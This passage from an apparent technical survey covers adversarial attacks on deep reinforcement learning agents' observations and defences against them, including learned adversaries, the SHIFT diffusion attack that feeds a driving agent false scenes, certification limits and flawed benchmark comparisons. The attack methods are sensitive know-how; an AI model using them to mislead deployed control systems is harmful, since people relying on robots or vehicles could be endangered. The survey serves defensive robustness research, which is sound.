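A model of machine maintenance suggests why. The machine wears out gradually, a repair costs 2, and a breakdown costs 5. The best policy is to repair the machine once wear passes a threshold. Cautious training lowers the threshold, so a slightly wrong reading of a badly worn machine is less likely to prevent a repair. If the agent is too cautious, it keeps repairing a machine that works well, and the repairs cost more than they save.

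The results for large budgets need careful interpretation because the noise on Lunar Lander had σ = 0.05, while the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, the total variation distance can already reach 0.95, so the certificate depends almost entirely on the worst episodes. Cautious training aims to improve those episodes, so it is not surprising that it helps most at large budgets.

Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The proof by Kumar and colleagues justifies this for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, where no other attack does more harm in the worst case. The theorem is meant to cover other norms too, but under some of them the attacker gains by spreading the budget over several observations. Under the ℓ4 norm, for instance, two equal perturbations can have a combined Euclidean length 19% greater than a single perturbation that uses the whole budget.

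All these smoothing certificates apply to the noisy policy, and they hold with high confidence rather than certainty because they are computed from sampled episodes. The exact search by Oikarinen and colleagues has neither limitation, but it works only for short episodes.

### From return to safety

Even a certified return does not show that an agent is safe. A proof of safety has to cover the states the agent might reach, which requires some knowledge of how the environment reacts.

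CAROL, which Chenxi Yang and others proposed in 2023, learns a model of the environment along with the policy. It starts with a set of possible observations, computes bounds on the actions the policy might take, and uses the model to bound the states that might follow. Repeating this for several steps gives a lower bound on the reward, and CAROL trains the policy to raise this bound. Unlike CROP's tree search, this works with continuous actions. The same kind of calculation could check whether any reachable state is unsafe.

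However, the sets tend to grow with each step. If their width increases by 10% per step, they are 117 times as wide after 50 steps. The proof also holds in the real environment only if the model's errors stay within the assumed limits.

Testing is an alternative when no model is available. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for a policy from an outside supplier, where the buyer can send observations and receive actions but cannot inspect the network. An episode counts as a failure if the agent does not complete its task or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. The buyer runs 10,000 episodes for each type and level of disturbance and computes an upper limit on the failure probability. The policy passes if this limit is at most 5%.

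On one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run without going too fast. An agent trained only for reward completed the task in 98.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%. Another agent, whose training penalised unsafe behaviour, failed in 0.8% of episodes and passed the test with an upper limit of 1.0%.

Observation errors did far more damage than errors in carrying out actions. In a navigation task, the agent with the safety penalty failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, 3.0% with 10% random noise on its actions, and 68% with the same level of noise on its observations.

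CORE-RL also gives lower limits on the average reward, but these are much too loose. For the navigation agent with noisy actions, the average reward was 21.6 and the lower limit was −278. The formula depends on the range of possible rewards, and these numbers imply that GS and colleagues assumed a range of about 20,000.

The limits on failure apply only to the disturbances tested. Random noise rarely produces the errors an attacker would choose. GS and colleagues also tested attacks that do not need access to the network, but a stronger attack of the same size could cause more failures than the reported limit.

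## Testing trained policies with learned adversaries

A gradient search for harmful observations usually looks only one step ahead. A stronger test is to train a second agent solely to lower the first agent's return. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced this test in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*.

### The attacker's decision process

After training, the policy no longer changes, so an attacker can treat it as part of the environment. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues had already proved that the attacker then faces an ordinary MDP, in which

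- the state is the true state s,
- the attacker's action is the observation ŝ that it shows the agent,
- the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's reward,
- the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

The sum runs over the actions the agent might take on seeing ŝ. A large negative reward for any observation outside B(s) keeps the optimal attacker within its budget.

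In the three-state problem, the attacker receives −1 whenever the agent earns a reward and 0 otherwise, so no attack can have a return above 0. The attack from the earlier section keeps the agent from earning any reward, so its return is 0 and it is optimal.

Against a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic attack is optimal from every state, even where the agent has no optimal robust policy. Zhang and colleagues computed the optimal attack exactly in a small grid world. The attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell, which was enough to make an agent that normally reached its goal walk into a trap repeatedly. The agent used a table of actions instead of a neural network, so a smoother network would not have prevented this.

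For robots, a neural network has to approximate the optimal attacker. The network takes in the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. PPO trains the network on the negated rewards. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. It needs no access to the policy's weights or gradients, but it needs the true state, the reward and extensive training against the fixed policy. An attacker with a copy of the agent and a simulator could meet these requirements, but one who has access only to the deployed agent probably could not.

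### From random noise to PA-AD

Six attacks recur in the literature. Four of them already appeared in the tests of SA-PPO. In roughly increasing order of computation, these are random noise, the critic attack, maximal action difference (MAD) and robust Sarsa (RS), which has to train a Q-function first. SA-RL and PA-AD usually take more computation because they train an attacker by reinforcement learning. PA-AD, which Yanchao Sun and others proposed in 2022, trains a network to choose which action to trick the agent into taking. It then uses a gradient step to search for an observation that pushes the policy towards that action.

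PA-AD's network has much less to learn than SA-RL's when observations are large. On Ant, SA-RL's network outputs 111 numbers at every step, while PA-AD's outputs only 8, one for each motor. But PA-AD needs the policy's gradients, and the gradient step may fail to produce the intended action.

Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with the older attacks. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes.

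| | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

The ordinary Ant agent almost stopped moving under the RS attack and walked backwards under SA-RL. The experiments also included snooping, an attack for outsiders without direct access to the policy. It trains an imitation of the policy on 100 recorded episodes and runs MAD on the imitation. Snooping was usually about as strong as running MAD on the policy itself.

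Even under SA-RL, the return measured under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and it can be far too high. Liang and colleagues tested SA-PPO agents that were probably the same as those in the table, since their clean returns match. Under attack, their returns fell to 1,042 on Walker2d and −1,296 on Ant. The tests included PA-AD, which may explain why these returns are lower than those in the table. A new attack can lower the upper bound, but it cannot invalidate a correct return certificate, which is a lower bound on the worst-case return.

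Sampling error can instead make a policy's worst measured return too low. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 141. If 200 equally strong attackers were each tested over 50 episodes, the lowest of their averages would be nearly 400 below the true mean.

### Training against a learned adversary

Learned attackers can be used to train agents as well as test them. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), Zhang and colleagues train the agent for one round while a fixed attacker perturbs its observations. They then fix the agent, train the attacker for one round, and repeat. ATLA is the main uncertified alternative to the methods in earlier sections.

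Memory can also help a policy withstand a fixed attacker. The agent then faces a partially observable MDP, where one observation may stand for several true states and earlier observations help to tell them apart. In the grid world, a planning program for such problems found a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled out the attack. That policy was computed for one fixed attacker, though, and a new attacker trained against it might do better.

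On the robots, both the agents and their attackers used LSTMs, networks that carry information from one step to the next. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under six attacks: the five in the previous table and snooping.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
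| LSTM, ordinary training | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory helped little unless the policy was trained against an attacker. ATLA without memory did worse under attack than SA-PPO on all four robots, although the paper's text reports the opposite for Hopper and Walker2d. Combining ATLA, memory and the SA penalty worked best on all four. The penalty mattered most on Ant, where it raised the return under attack from 716 to 3,765. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ATLA correcting weaknesses in the policy's strategy while the penalty makes the network smoother.

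These agents have no robustness certificate. They learned to resist the attackers used in training, and the penalty relied on a two-step gradient search because convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for LSTMs. Training also took longer, with 5 million steps instead of 2 million on three of the robots.

The figures describe typical agents rather than the best ones. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, ranked them by their lowest return under the random, critic, MAD and RS attacks, and picked the median. They then tested only that agent against SA-RL, training 100 to 200 attackers under different settings.

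### 2,328 attackers per policy

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a much larger test comparing their RaC methods with earlier ones. For each of eight methods on each of three robots, they trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS attackers. These 2,328 attackers cover 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds each. Earlier papers had used roughly 30 to 216. Each set took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and all 24 sets took about 33,000, or nearly four years on a single processor. Training one of the tested policies took two to three hours.

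Researchers train many attackers because one that is strong against one policy may be weak against another. In their paper on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues ran PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against agents from six defences. They listed the strongest 5% for each defence, and the lists had little in common. A researcher who tunes the attack on an old method and reuses the settings on a new one may therefore overestimate the new method's robustness. Sampling settings at random took less computation, but even 56 samples found no stronger RS attack than the full grid did.

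The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under the three kinds of attack.

| | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
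| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Without the SA penalty, WocaR-RL's return on HalfCheetah fell from 5,666 to −89 under attack. Adding the penalty improved both RADIAL and WocaR-RL under every attack on every robot. The penalty on its own preserved 77% of the return on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d the return fell from 6,129 to 401. On Hopper, every method lost at least 43% of its return.

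A RaC method had the highest return under attack on each robot, but the RaC methods were also tried with more combinations of settings. Andam and colleagues report the agent that did best under attack, so a larger search tends to produce a higher score. For each choice of learning rates, the settings listed in the paper give 8 combinations for SA and 48 for RaC-SA, counting its three tolerances. RaC-SA's best results came from a different tolerance on each robot.

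The attackers were not optimal either. An optimal SA-RL attacker would never do worse than RS, because it could copy any RS attack. But RS, which took the least computation, produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 agents.

The figures are also interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the 1,000 episodes. If an attack made a robot fall over immediately in 20% of episodes and had no effect in the rest, the interquartile mean would not change. Under RS, RaC-Radial scored 4,849 on Walker2d with a standard deviation of 2,002, which would be consistent with complete failure in about one in five episodes. SA scored 401 on the same robot with a standard deviation of 2,097, so some of the omitted episodes probably went well. These figures are therefore not, strictly, upper bounds on the worst-case average return.

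### Different results for the same methods

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) had tested three of these methods the previous December in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, as baselines for their own method. They used the same robots and perturbation budgets, and their attacks included RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. Their version of WocaR-RL includes the SA penalty. The table compares their results for the median of 17 agents with those for the best agents that Andam and colleagues selected.

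| | Best agent after selection | Median of 17 agents |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,780 / 1,443 |
| HalfCheetah, RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 4,739 / 1,327 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL with SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 4,723 / 2,270 |
| Hopper, SA | 3,555 / 1,129 | 3,518 / 1,286 |
| Hopper, RADIAL | 3,487 / 859 | 3,254 / 993 |
| Hopper, WocaR-RL with SA | 3,147 / 1,151 | 3,629 / 1,171 |
| Walker2d, SA | 6,129 / 401 | 4,875 / 997 |
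| Walker2d, RADIAL | 3,114 / 543 | 2,531 / 426 |
| Walker2d, WocaR-RL with SA | 4,800 / 4,444 | 4,226 / 1,064 |

On Hopper, returns under attack differ by less than 160. On HalfCheetah, the two SA agents earn similar returns without an attack, but under attack one earns 3,796 and the other 1,443.

Selection probably accounts for much of this. Andam and colleagues trained agents with many settings, discarded those with low clean returns, tested the rest against 40 RS attackers and discarded the agents that did poorly. They then ran the full set of attackers on the remaining agents and reported the best. If the attacked return varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1,000, the best of 17 runs would be about 1,800 above the median on average.

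But selection cannot explain SA's results on Walker2d, where the selected agent did worse under attack than the median agent. The selected agent's clean return was 1,254 higher, so the screening may have led to the choice of a fast policy that falls easily.

The two groups also ran different code. Li and colleagues used the official implementations, while Andam and colleagues rewrote all the methods and corrected the bug in the SA penalty's gradient search. Andam and colleagues list other differences between the official code and the published methods. RADIAL's code uses a different loss from its paper. The WocaR-RL code leaves out the extra weight for critical states, and it computes the attacker's options for a perturbation of 0.01 on every robot, whatever the actual budget. Most earlier code also runs on old versions of the MuJoCo simulator.

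The attack that is most often strongest also seems to differ between the two studies. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, PA-AD produced the lowest return for 10 of the 20 agents, and RS for only 3. Andam and colleagues found that RS was most often the strongest attack, while PA-AD was the strongest least often, for 3 of 24 agents. Neither set of results shows how robust a method is in general, since each depends on the code, the selection and the attackers.

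### What a fair test would fix

A fair comparison would use the same code and simulator for every method and try the same number of settings. It would also

- tune the attackers separately for each policy,
- choose the agents with one set of attackers and score them with another,
- report the median and the spread over training runs as well as the best agent,
- give the mean return and the share of failed episodes, so that rare disasters count.

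Results for both the best and the median agent are useful. A developer who can train and attack many agents will deploy the best one, and the median shows what a single training run is likely to produce.

Equal training time is harder to define. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps, and ATLA without memory or the SA penalty scored only 343 under attack on HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues reported 2,170 for the same version of ATLA, but they had trained it for 5 million steps because learning under attack is slower.

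Andam and colleagues also suggest averaging over the strongest few percent of attackers instead of reporting only the minimum. This can change the ranking. On Walker2d, the SA agent looks worse than their new method when the average covers up to 2% of the attackers, and better when it covers more. However, an attacker who can try many settings will use the best one, so the minimum is the relevant figure for the worst case. The average also rises if the tester adds weak attackers to the grid.

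### Training on reweighted episodes

The new method is adversarial importance sampling, or Advis. Like WocaR-RL, it trains for the return under a long series of attacks without playing any attacked episodes, but it needs no extra critic.

Importance sampling estimates how well one policy would do from episodes that another policy played. It gives more weight to episodes that the first policy would have produced more often. Andam and colleagues use the ordinary episodes from PPO training and take RADIAL's artificial probabilities, lowest for good actions and highest for bad ones, as the policy under attack. An episode's weight is the product, over its steps, of

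(probability of the action under attack) / (probability of the action without attack)

In a two-step episode, suppose the bounds lower the probability of a good action from 0.5 to 0.4 at one step and raise that of a bad action from 0.2 to 0.3 at the other. The episode's weight is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so it counts for 20% more than it would without an attack. The estimated return under attack is the weighted average of the episodes' returns. One version of the training loss penalises the amount by which this estimate falls below the clean return.

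Multiplying ratios over a long episode produces unstable weights. For example, a ratio of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 0.00004. Andam and colleagues therefore work with short sections of episodes, limit extreme weights and, in some versions, divide the weights by their total.

They describe the result as an unbiased or consistent estimate of worst-case performance, but RADIAL's artificial probabilities do not generally add up to 1, so they do not form a policy. In the earlier PPO example, the mean action is 1.5, σ is 0.5 and the bounds on the mean are 1.0 and 2.0. If actions above 1.5 are good and the rest are bad, the probabilities add up to about 1.058. Over 100 such steps, the average weight would be more than 250 instead of 1. Dividing by the total removes this inflation but does not turn the probabilities into those of a real attack. As with WocaR-RL, the recorded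 episodes may also lack the states an attacker would lead the agent into. The estimate can therefore guide training, but it does not certify worst-case performance.

It works well as a training signal. Under attack from the same 2,328 adversaries, Advis's return fell from 4,781 to 4,111 on HalfCheetah, from 2,600 to 1,569 on Hopper and from 4,627 to 2,155 on Walker2d. These attacked returns were higher than those of SA, RADIAL and WocaR-RL used alone on all three robots. With similar batch sizes, Advis trained in 1.7 hours, compared with 2.2 for SA. The paper leaves combinations with the SA penalty out of this comparison. RADIAL and WocaR-RL with that penalty had higher attacked returns than Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but Advis did better on Hopper than all eight methods in the larger comparison.

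## Changes to observations that the certificate does not cover

A certificate covers only the observations in its perturbation set. The proof can be correct for that set even if the set poorly describes the real sensor or attacker. In most Atari experiments, each pixel may change by at most one brightness level. If a camera's automatic exposure brightens the picture by five levels, the resulting picture is outside that set.

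The experiments apply the same limit to every input, but the theory does not require this. Zhang and colleagues define the perturbation set as any set of observations that suits the task, such as those a sensor with bounded error could produce. Their bound on the loss of return holds for all such sets.

### Tilted, blurred and brightened screens

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on visual changes that an attacker can make without knowing anything about the network. On Pong, the changes were to

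- multiply each pixel's brightness by 1.7 and add 40,
- replace each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it, which blurs the picture,
- rotate the screen by 3°,
- shift it by two pixels in one direction and one in the other,
- distort the perspective, moving the corners by up to three pixels,
- add compression artefacts like those in a JPEG file.

The table gives the impact of each change, which is the drop in score divided by the largest possible drop. An impact of 1 means the agent got the lowest possible score.

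| | BankHeist: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |

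Almost every agent's performance collapsed, with or without robust training. The clear exception is SA-DQN on BankHeist, whose performance barely changed under the blur. These results are weak evidence about which agent is more robust, because the changes were already strong enough to make the ordinary agents fail.

Korkmaz therefore also varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but barely affected the ordinary agent. Korkmaz concludes that training against small pixel changes can make agents less robust to natural ones. Gradient attacks mostly add fine detail, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole picture, so an agent trained to resist gradient attacks may become more sensitive to brightness. This explanation is plausible, but the supporting analysis compares the altered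 images and does not test what the agents learned.

None of this contradicts the certificates. Even the smallest of these brightness changes is about three times the usual training budget of one level.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated four of the tests and got mixed results. The table shows the returns.

| | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN |
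|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

On Freeway, SA-DQN performed better than the ordinary agent under brightness changes and blur but worse under rotation and shifts. On Pong, it never performed worse than the ordinary agent, though a one-pixel shift defeated both.

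A larger ε does not solve the problem of shifts. If the ball in Pong is 150 levels brighter than the background, shifting the screen by one pixel changes some pixels by 150 levels. A set that allows changes this large at every pixel also contains screens with no ball, and no agent can play well on those.

A set designed for the particular change works better. If the screen can shift by up to two whole pixels in each direction, there are only 25 possible screens, and a program can check them all. A change in brightness and contrast depends on two numbers, the factor that multiplies each pixel value and the amount added to it. The program could treat these as the network's inputs and use convex relaxation to bound the outputs over a range of both.

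### Pictures of a different situation

Rotating an observation or changing its brightness leaves the content of the scene intact. Sun and colleagues argue that the usual pixel attacks also leave the content intact, and that this is why defences against them look so successful. Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the observation with a generated image that looks normal but has different content, such as a crosswalk without its pedestrians.

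The attack uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary episodes to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. The model turns random noise into a frame over several rounds. In each round, a gradient step pushes the frame towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to reconstruct ordinary frames, then corrects the frame if it looks unnatural.

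SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true past frames and changes a detail, such as the position of the ball in Pong. SHIFT-I continues from the frames the agent has already seen, including false ones, so it can build a consistent but false sequence of events. For example, a driving agent might see itself pass a crosswalk while the car is still approaching it.

The next table gives the return under SHIFT-O and then SHIFT-I when the attacker replaces every frame. AirSim is a driving simulator. DMBP is a defence that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true observation from the current and earlier ones.

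| | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-RL | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| Belief-based method | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

The belief-based method of Sun and Zheng kept a high score on Pong under large pixel changes, but here it lost nearly every point. Training against small pixel changes still helped on Freeway, perhaps because that game is an easy test. In AirSim, SA-DQN and WocaR-RL did worse than the ordinary agent, although each figure is an average of only ten runs.

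SHIFT-O reduced SA-DQN's score on Pong to −20.8 even when it replaced only a quarter of the frames, chosen where the agent's Q-values differed most between actions.

These pictures can be close to the true ones by some measures, such as Euclidean distance. If the ball covers 2 × 2 pixels and is 150 levels brighter than the background, moving it changes eight pixels by 150 levels each. That change has a Euclidean length of 424 levels, about the same as changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 screen by five levels, although only moving the ball changes which action is right.

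For this reason, a useful certificate usually can't cover such pictures. An agent that provably takes the same action wherever the ball appears is ignoring the ball's position. As in the three-state problem, if the attacker can show the agent a perfect picture of another state, no action chosen from that picture alone can be right in both the true state and the one shown.

The agent then needs other information, which could reveal either version of SHIFT. Under SHIFT-O, objects may vanish from one frame to the next, which an agent with memory could notice. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but a single true observation can expose it. The jumps may be hard to notice in practice, since two simple detectors that compared consecutive frames on Freeway missed both versions.

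The attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must know the policy and its defences, see the true state at every step, and spend about 0.2 seconds generating each picture.

### One budget for unlike inputs

A robot's inputs differ in their units and in how much they matter. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) took a PPO agent controlling Hopper and added a constant error to one input at a time. Without errors, the agent's return was 3,548. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle had no visible effect (the return was 3,584), but the same error in the torso's height cut the return to 1,094, and in its angular velocity to 415.

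Chen and colleagues therefore give every input its own limit. Each limit also varies with the state, because a robot about to fall tolerates less error than a stable one. The designer chooses β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return. The program then searches for the limits with the largest sum, averaged over the states visited, that keep the loss within β.

An exact solution would require knowing which states the agent visits under attack. Chen and colleagues use the states it visits without an attack, and add a penalty for changes in the policy to allow for the difference. They also approximate the harm of an error by a quadratic function. If no limit reaches its permitted minimum or maximum, the solution is

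rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s)

Here rᵢ(s) is the limit for input i in state s, and gᵢ(s) measures how strongly a very small error in that input affects the expected advantage of the agent's action. Mᵢ(s) measures how quickly the estimated harm and the penalty grow with larger errors. The constant κ is the same everywhere, and the program sets it from recorded episodes to match β. For example, if κ = 0.06 and g = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for an input with M = 0.5 and 0.01 for one with M = 5.

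The table shows how this changes the evaluation on HalfCheetah by listing the largest loss of discounted return under four attacks. ATLA is the method that trains against a learned adversary.

| | Discounted return without attack | Loss, ε = 0.15 for all inputs | Loss, β = 20 | Loss, β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 321.2 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| ATLA | 345.7 | 171.9 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
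| WocaR-RL | 331.4 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

With the same ε for every agent, PPO loses 33 times as much as SA-PPO. With the new sets the losses are closer together, because a more robust agent faces larger errors. The return under attack therefore no longer shows which agent is more robust, and the limits are the better measure. On Hopper with β = 40, the strongest learned attack reduced SA-PPO's total reward from 3,203 to 1,198 and PPO's only from 3,472 to 2,490, but SA-PPO's limits were larger for nearly every input.

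β is a target rather than a guarantee. The measured loss stayed within it in 77% of 48 tests, and with β = 40 one agent lost 128. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the loss can exceed β. For γ = 0.99, a penalty weight of 0.25 and advantages of at most 1, however, it allows an excess of about two million.

Discounting also hides late failures, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. With β = 20, the attack reduced the ATLA agent's discounted return on Hopper by less than a tenth but cut its total reward by about half, from 3,228 to 1,574.

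These sets depend on the policy's sensitivity, not on the sensors. A policy that is sensitive to errors in height gets a small limit for height, however inaccurate the height sensor is. A designer can use the limits to identify which inputs need a good sensor, but not to judge whether the installed sensor is good enough.

### From a data sheet to ε

To answer it, the designer has to express the sensor's error in the network's units. Robot policies usually receive normalised observations: the program subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both recorded during training. The mean cancels when comparing a true reading with a wrong one, so

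ε for an input = largest sensor error / standard deviation of that input

Suppose a walking robot has the following three inputs.

| | Largest sensor error | Standard deviation in training | ε needed | Error allowed at ε = 0.075 | Error allowed at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body height | 2 cm | 10 cm | 0.2 | 0.75 cm | 2 cm |
| Joint angle | 0.5° | 10° | 0.05 | 0.75° | 2° |
| Joint speed | 3°/s | 120°/s | 0.025 | 9°/s | 24°/s |

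A certificate at 0.075, the usual budget for Hopper, would not cover the real error in height. A single ε of 0.2 covers all three sensors, but allows four times the real error in the joint angle and eight times the real error in the joint speed. The certificate may then fail because of errors that never occur.

Everett and colleagues avoid this by giving each input its own limit. Bound propagation already starts from an interval for each input, so unequal widths need no extra computation. If a hidden unit adds the three inputs with a weight of 1 each, the half-width of its interval is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.275, compared with 0.6 for a single ε of 0.2. An input that the agent knows exactly, such as a commanded speed, can have a limit of 0.

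Several details can change the result:

- Many data sheets give a standard deviation instead of a maximum. With a standard deviation of 0.5 cm and independent normal errors, about 6% of 1,000-step episodes would contain a height error above 2 cm.
- Delay counts as an error too. If a joint turns at 200° per second and its reading arrives 10 milliseconds late, the angle is off by 2°. That alone requires an ε of 0.2 instead of 0.05.
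- The normalisation must stay fixed after certification. If the robot learns to walk more steadily and the program updates the standard deviation of its height to 5 cm, the same sensor error of 2 cm corresponds to an ε of 0.4.

### What defenders can reply

An engineer can check a stated set against a data sheet or a test bench, as in this example. "Natural" or "realistic" changes are harder to define precisely. Sun and colleagues define a realistic picture by its distance from the screens that can occur in the game, but they cannot compute that distance and use a network's reconstruction error instead.

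Defenders can also point out that a certificate still rules out one class of failure. Nie and colleagues cite Korkmaz's finding but still aim for an action that stays the same within ε of every state. If a robot's sensors meet their specifications, that would rule out sensor error as a cause of accidents. In practice, researchers have certified only the states they checked, so they can rule out sensor error only in those states.

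This second reply holds only if certified training does not make other failures more likely. Korkmaz's brightness tests suggest that it can, while the tests by Sun and colleagues had mixed results. A developer can check this for a particular agent by also training an ordinary version and running both on the same shifted, blurred and brightened screens.

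## The price in clean return

Some robust agents get a much lower return than ordinary agents when they are not attacked, while others get a higher one. A lower return can have four causes. The task may have no policy that does well both with and without an attack. Loose bounds may make training penalise harmless weights. Training may fail to find a good robust policy even though one exists. The objective may prepare the agent for attacks worse than any it will face.

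### When the attack hides the right action

Suppose an agent reaches a junction where a sign shows whether its goal is to the left or to the right. Both are equally likely, and the agent earns 1 for choosing correctly. If it always follows the sign, it earns 1 without an attack and 0 if an attacker swaps the sign. If it flips a coin, it earns 0.5 either way. An agent that follows the sign with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, earns p without an attack and 1 − p under attack. Raising the return under attack therefore lowers the clean return by the same amount.

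No training method can avoid this loss of clean return, because it comes from the task. The three-state problem is another example, since an agent there must give up some of its clean return of 100 to guarantee anything from S1.

### When no attack changes the best action

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* limits the attacker at each state s to observations in the perturbation set whose optimal action is the same as at s. The attacker then cannot hide the right action, so in the resulting model, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), the optimal policy of the ordinary MDP is also the best robust policy from every state.

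The optimal policy takes the same action in state s and at every observation the attacker may show there, so no attack changes its return. No other policy earns more without an attack, and the worst attack cannot raise a policy's return, so no other policy can guarantee a higher return.

The result depends heavily on the assumption, which fails near a decision boundary. If the outputs of the toy network from the first section are the true optimal values, the best action changes from a2 to a1 at x = 0.325. When the true state is x = 0.35, a1 is worth 1.05 and a2 is worth 0.95. With ε = 0.1, an ordinary attacker can show the agent any x from 0.25 to 0.45, including values where a2 looks better. The ISA-MDP does not let the attacker show any x below 0.325.

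In this example, leaving them out hides only a small loss. The agent gives up 0.1 by taking a2 at x = 0.35, and at most 0.4 at any state within reach of the boundary. But small losses can add up over an episode, as they did for CARRL in the three-state problem. And if the values jump at the boundary, as they might at the edge of a cliff, even one wrong action can be disastrous.

The paper argues that such states are rare and estimates that their volume shrinks like εᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. The estimate is right if the best actions are tied only at isolated points. Usually, though, ties form a boundary between two regions, so the affected volume shrinks only in proportion to ε and can be large. Suppose a state consists of 100 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the best action depends on whether their average is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each number by 0.05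 can hide the right action in about 92% of states.

On Pong, the assumption that perturbations leave the optimal action unchanged is plausible when each pixel changes by at most one brightness level, because screens that need different actions usually differ by more. The assumption fits robots less well. The existence proof covers only finite sets of actions, and if the best force on a joint varies even slightly with the joint's angle, neighbouring states have different optimal actions, so the ISA-MDP excludes almost every perturbation.

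### Average errors and largest errors

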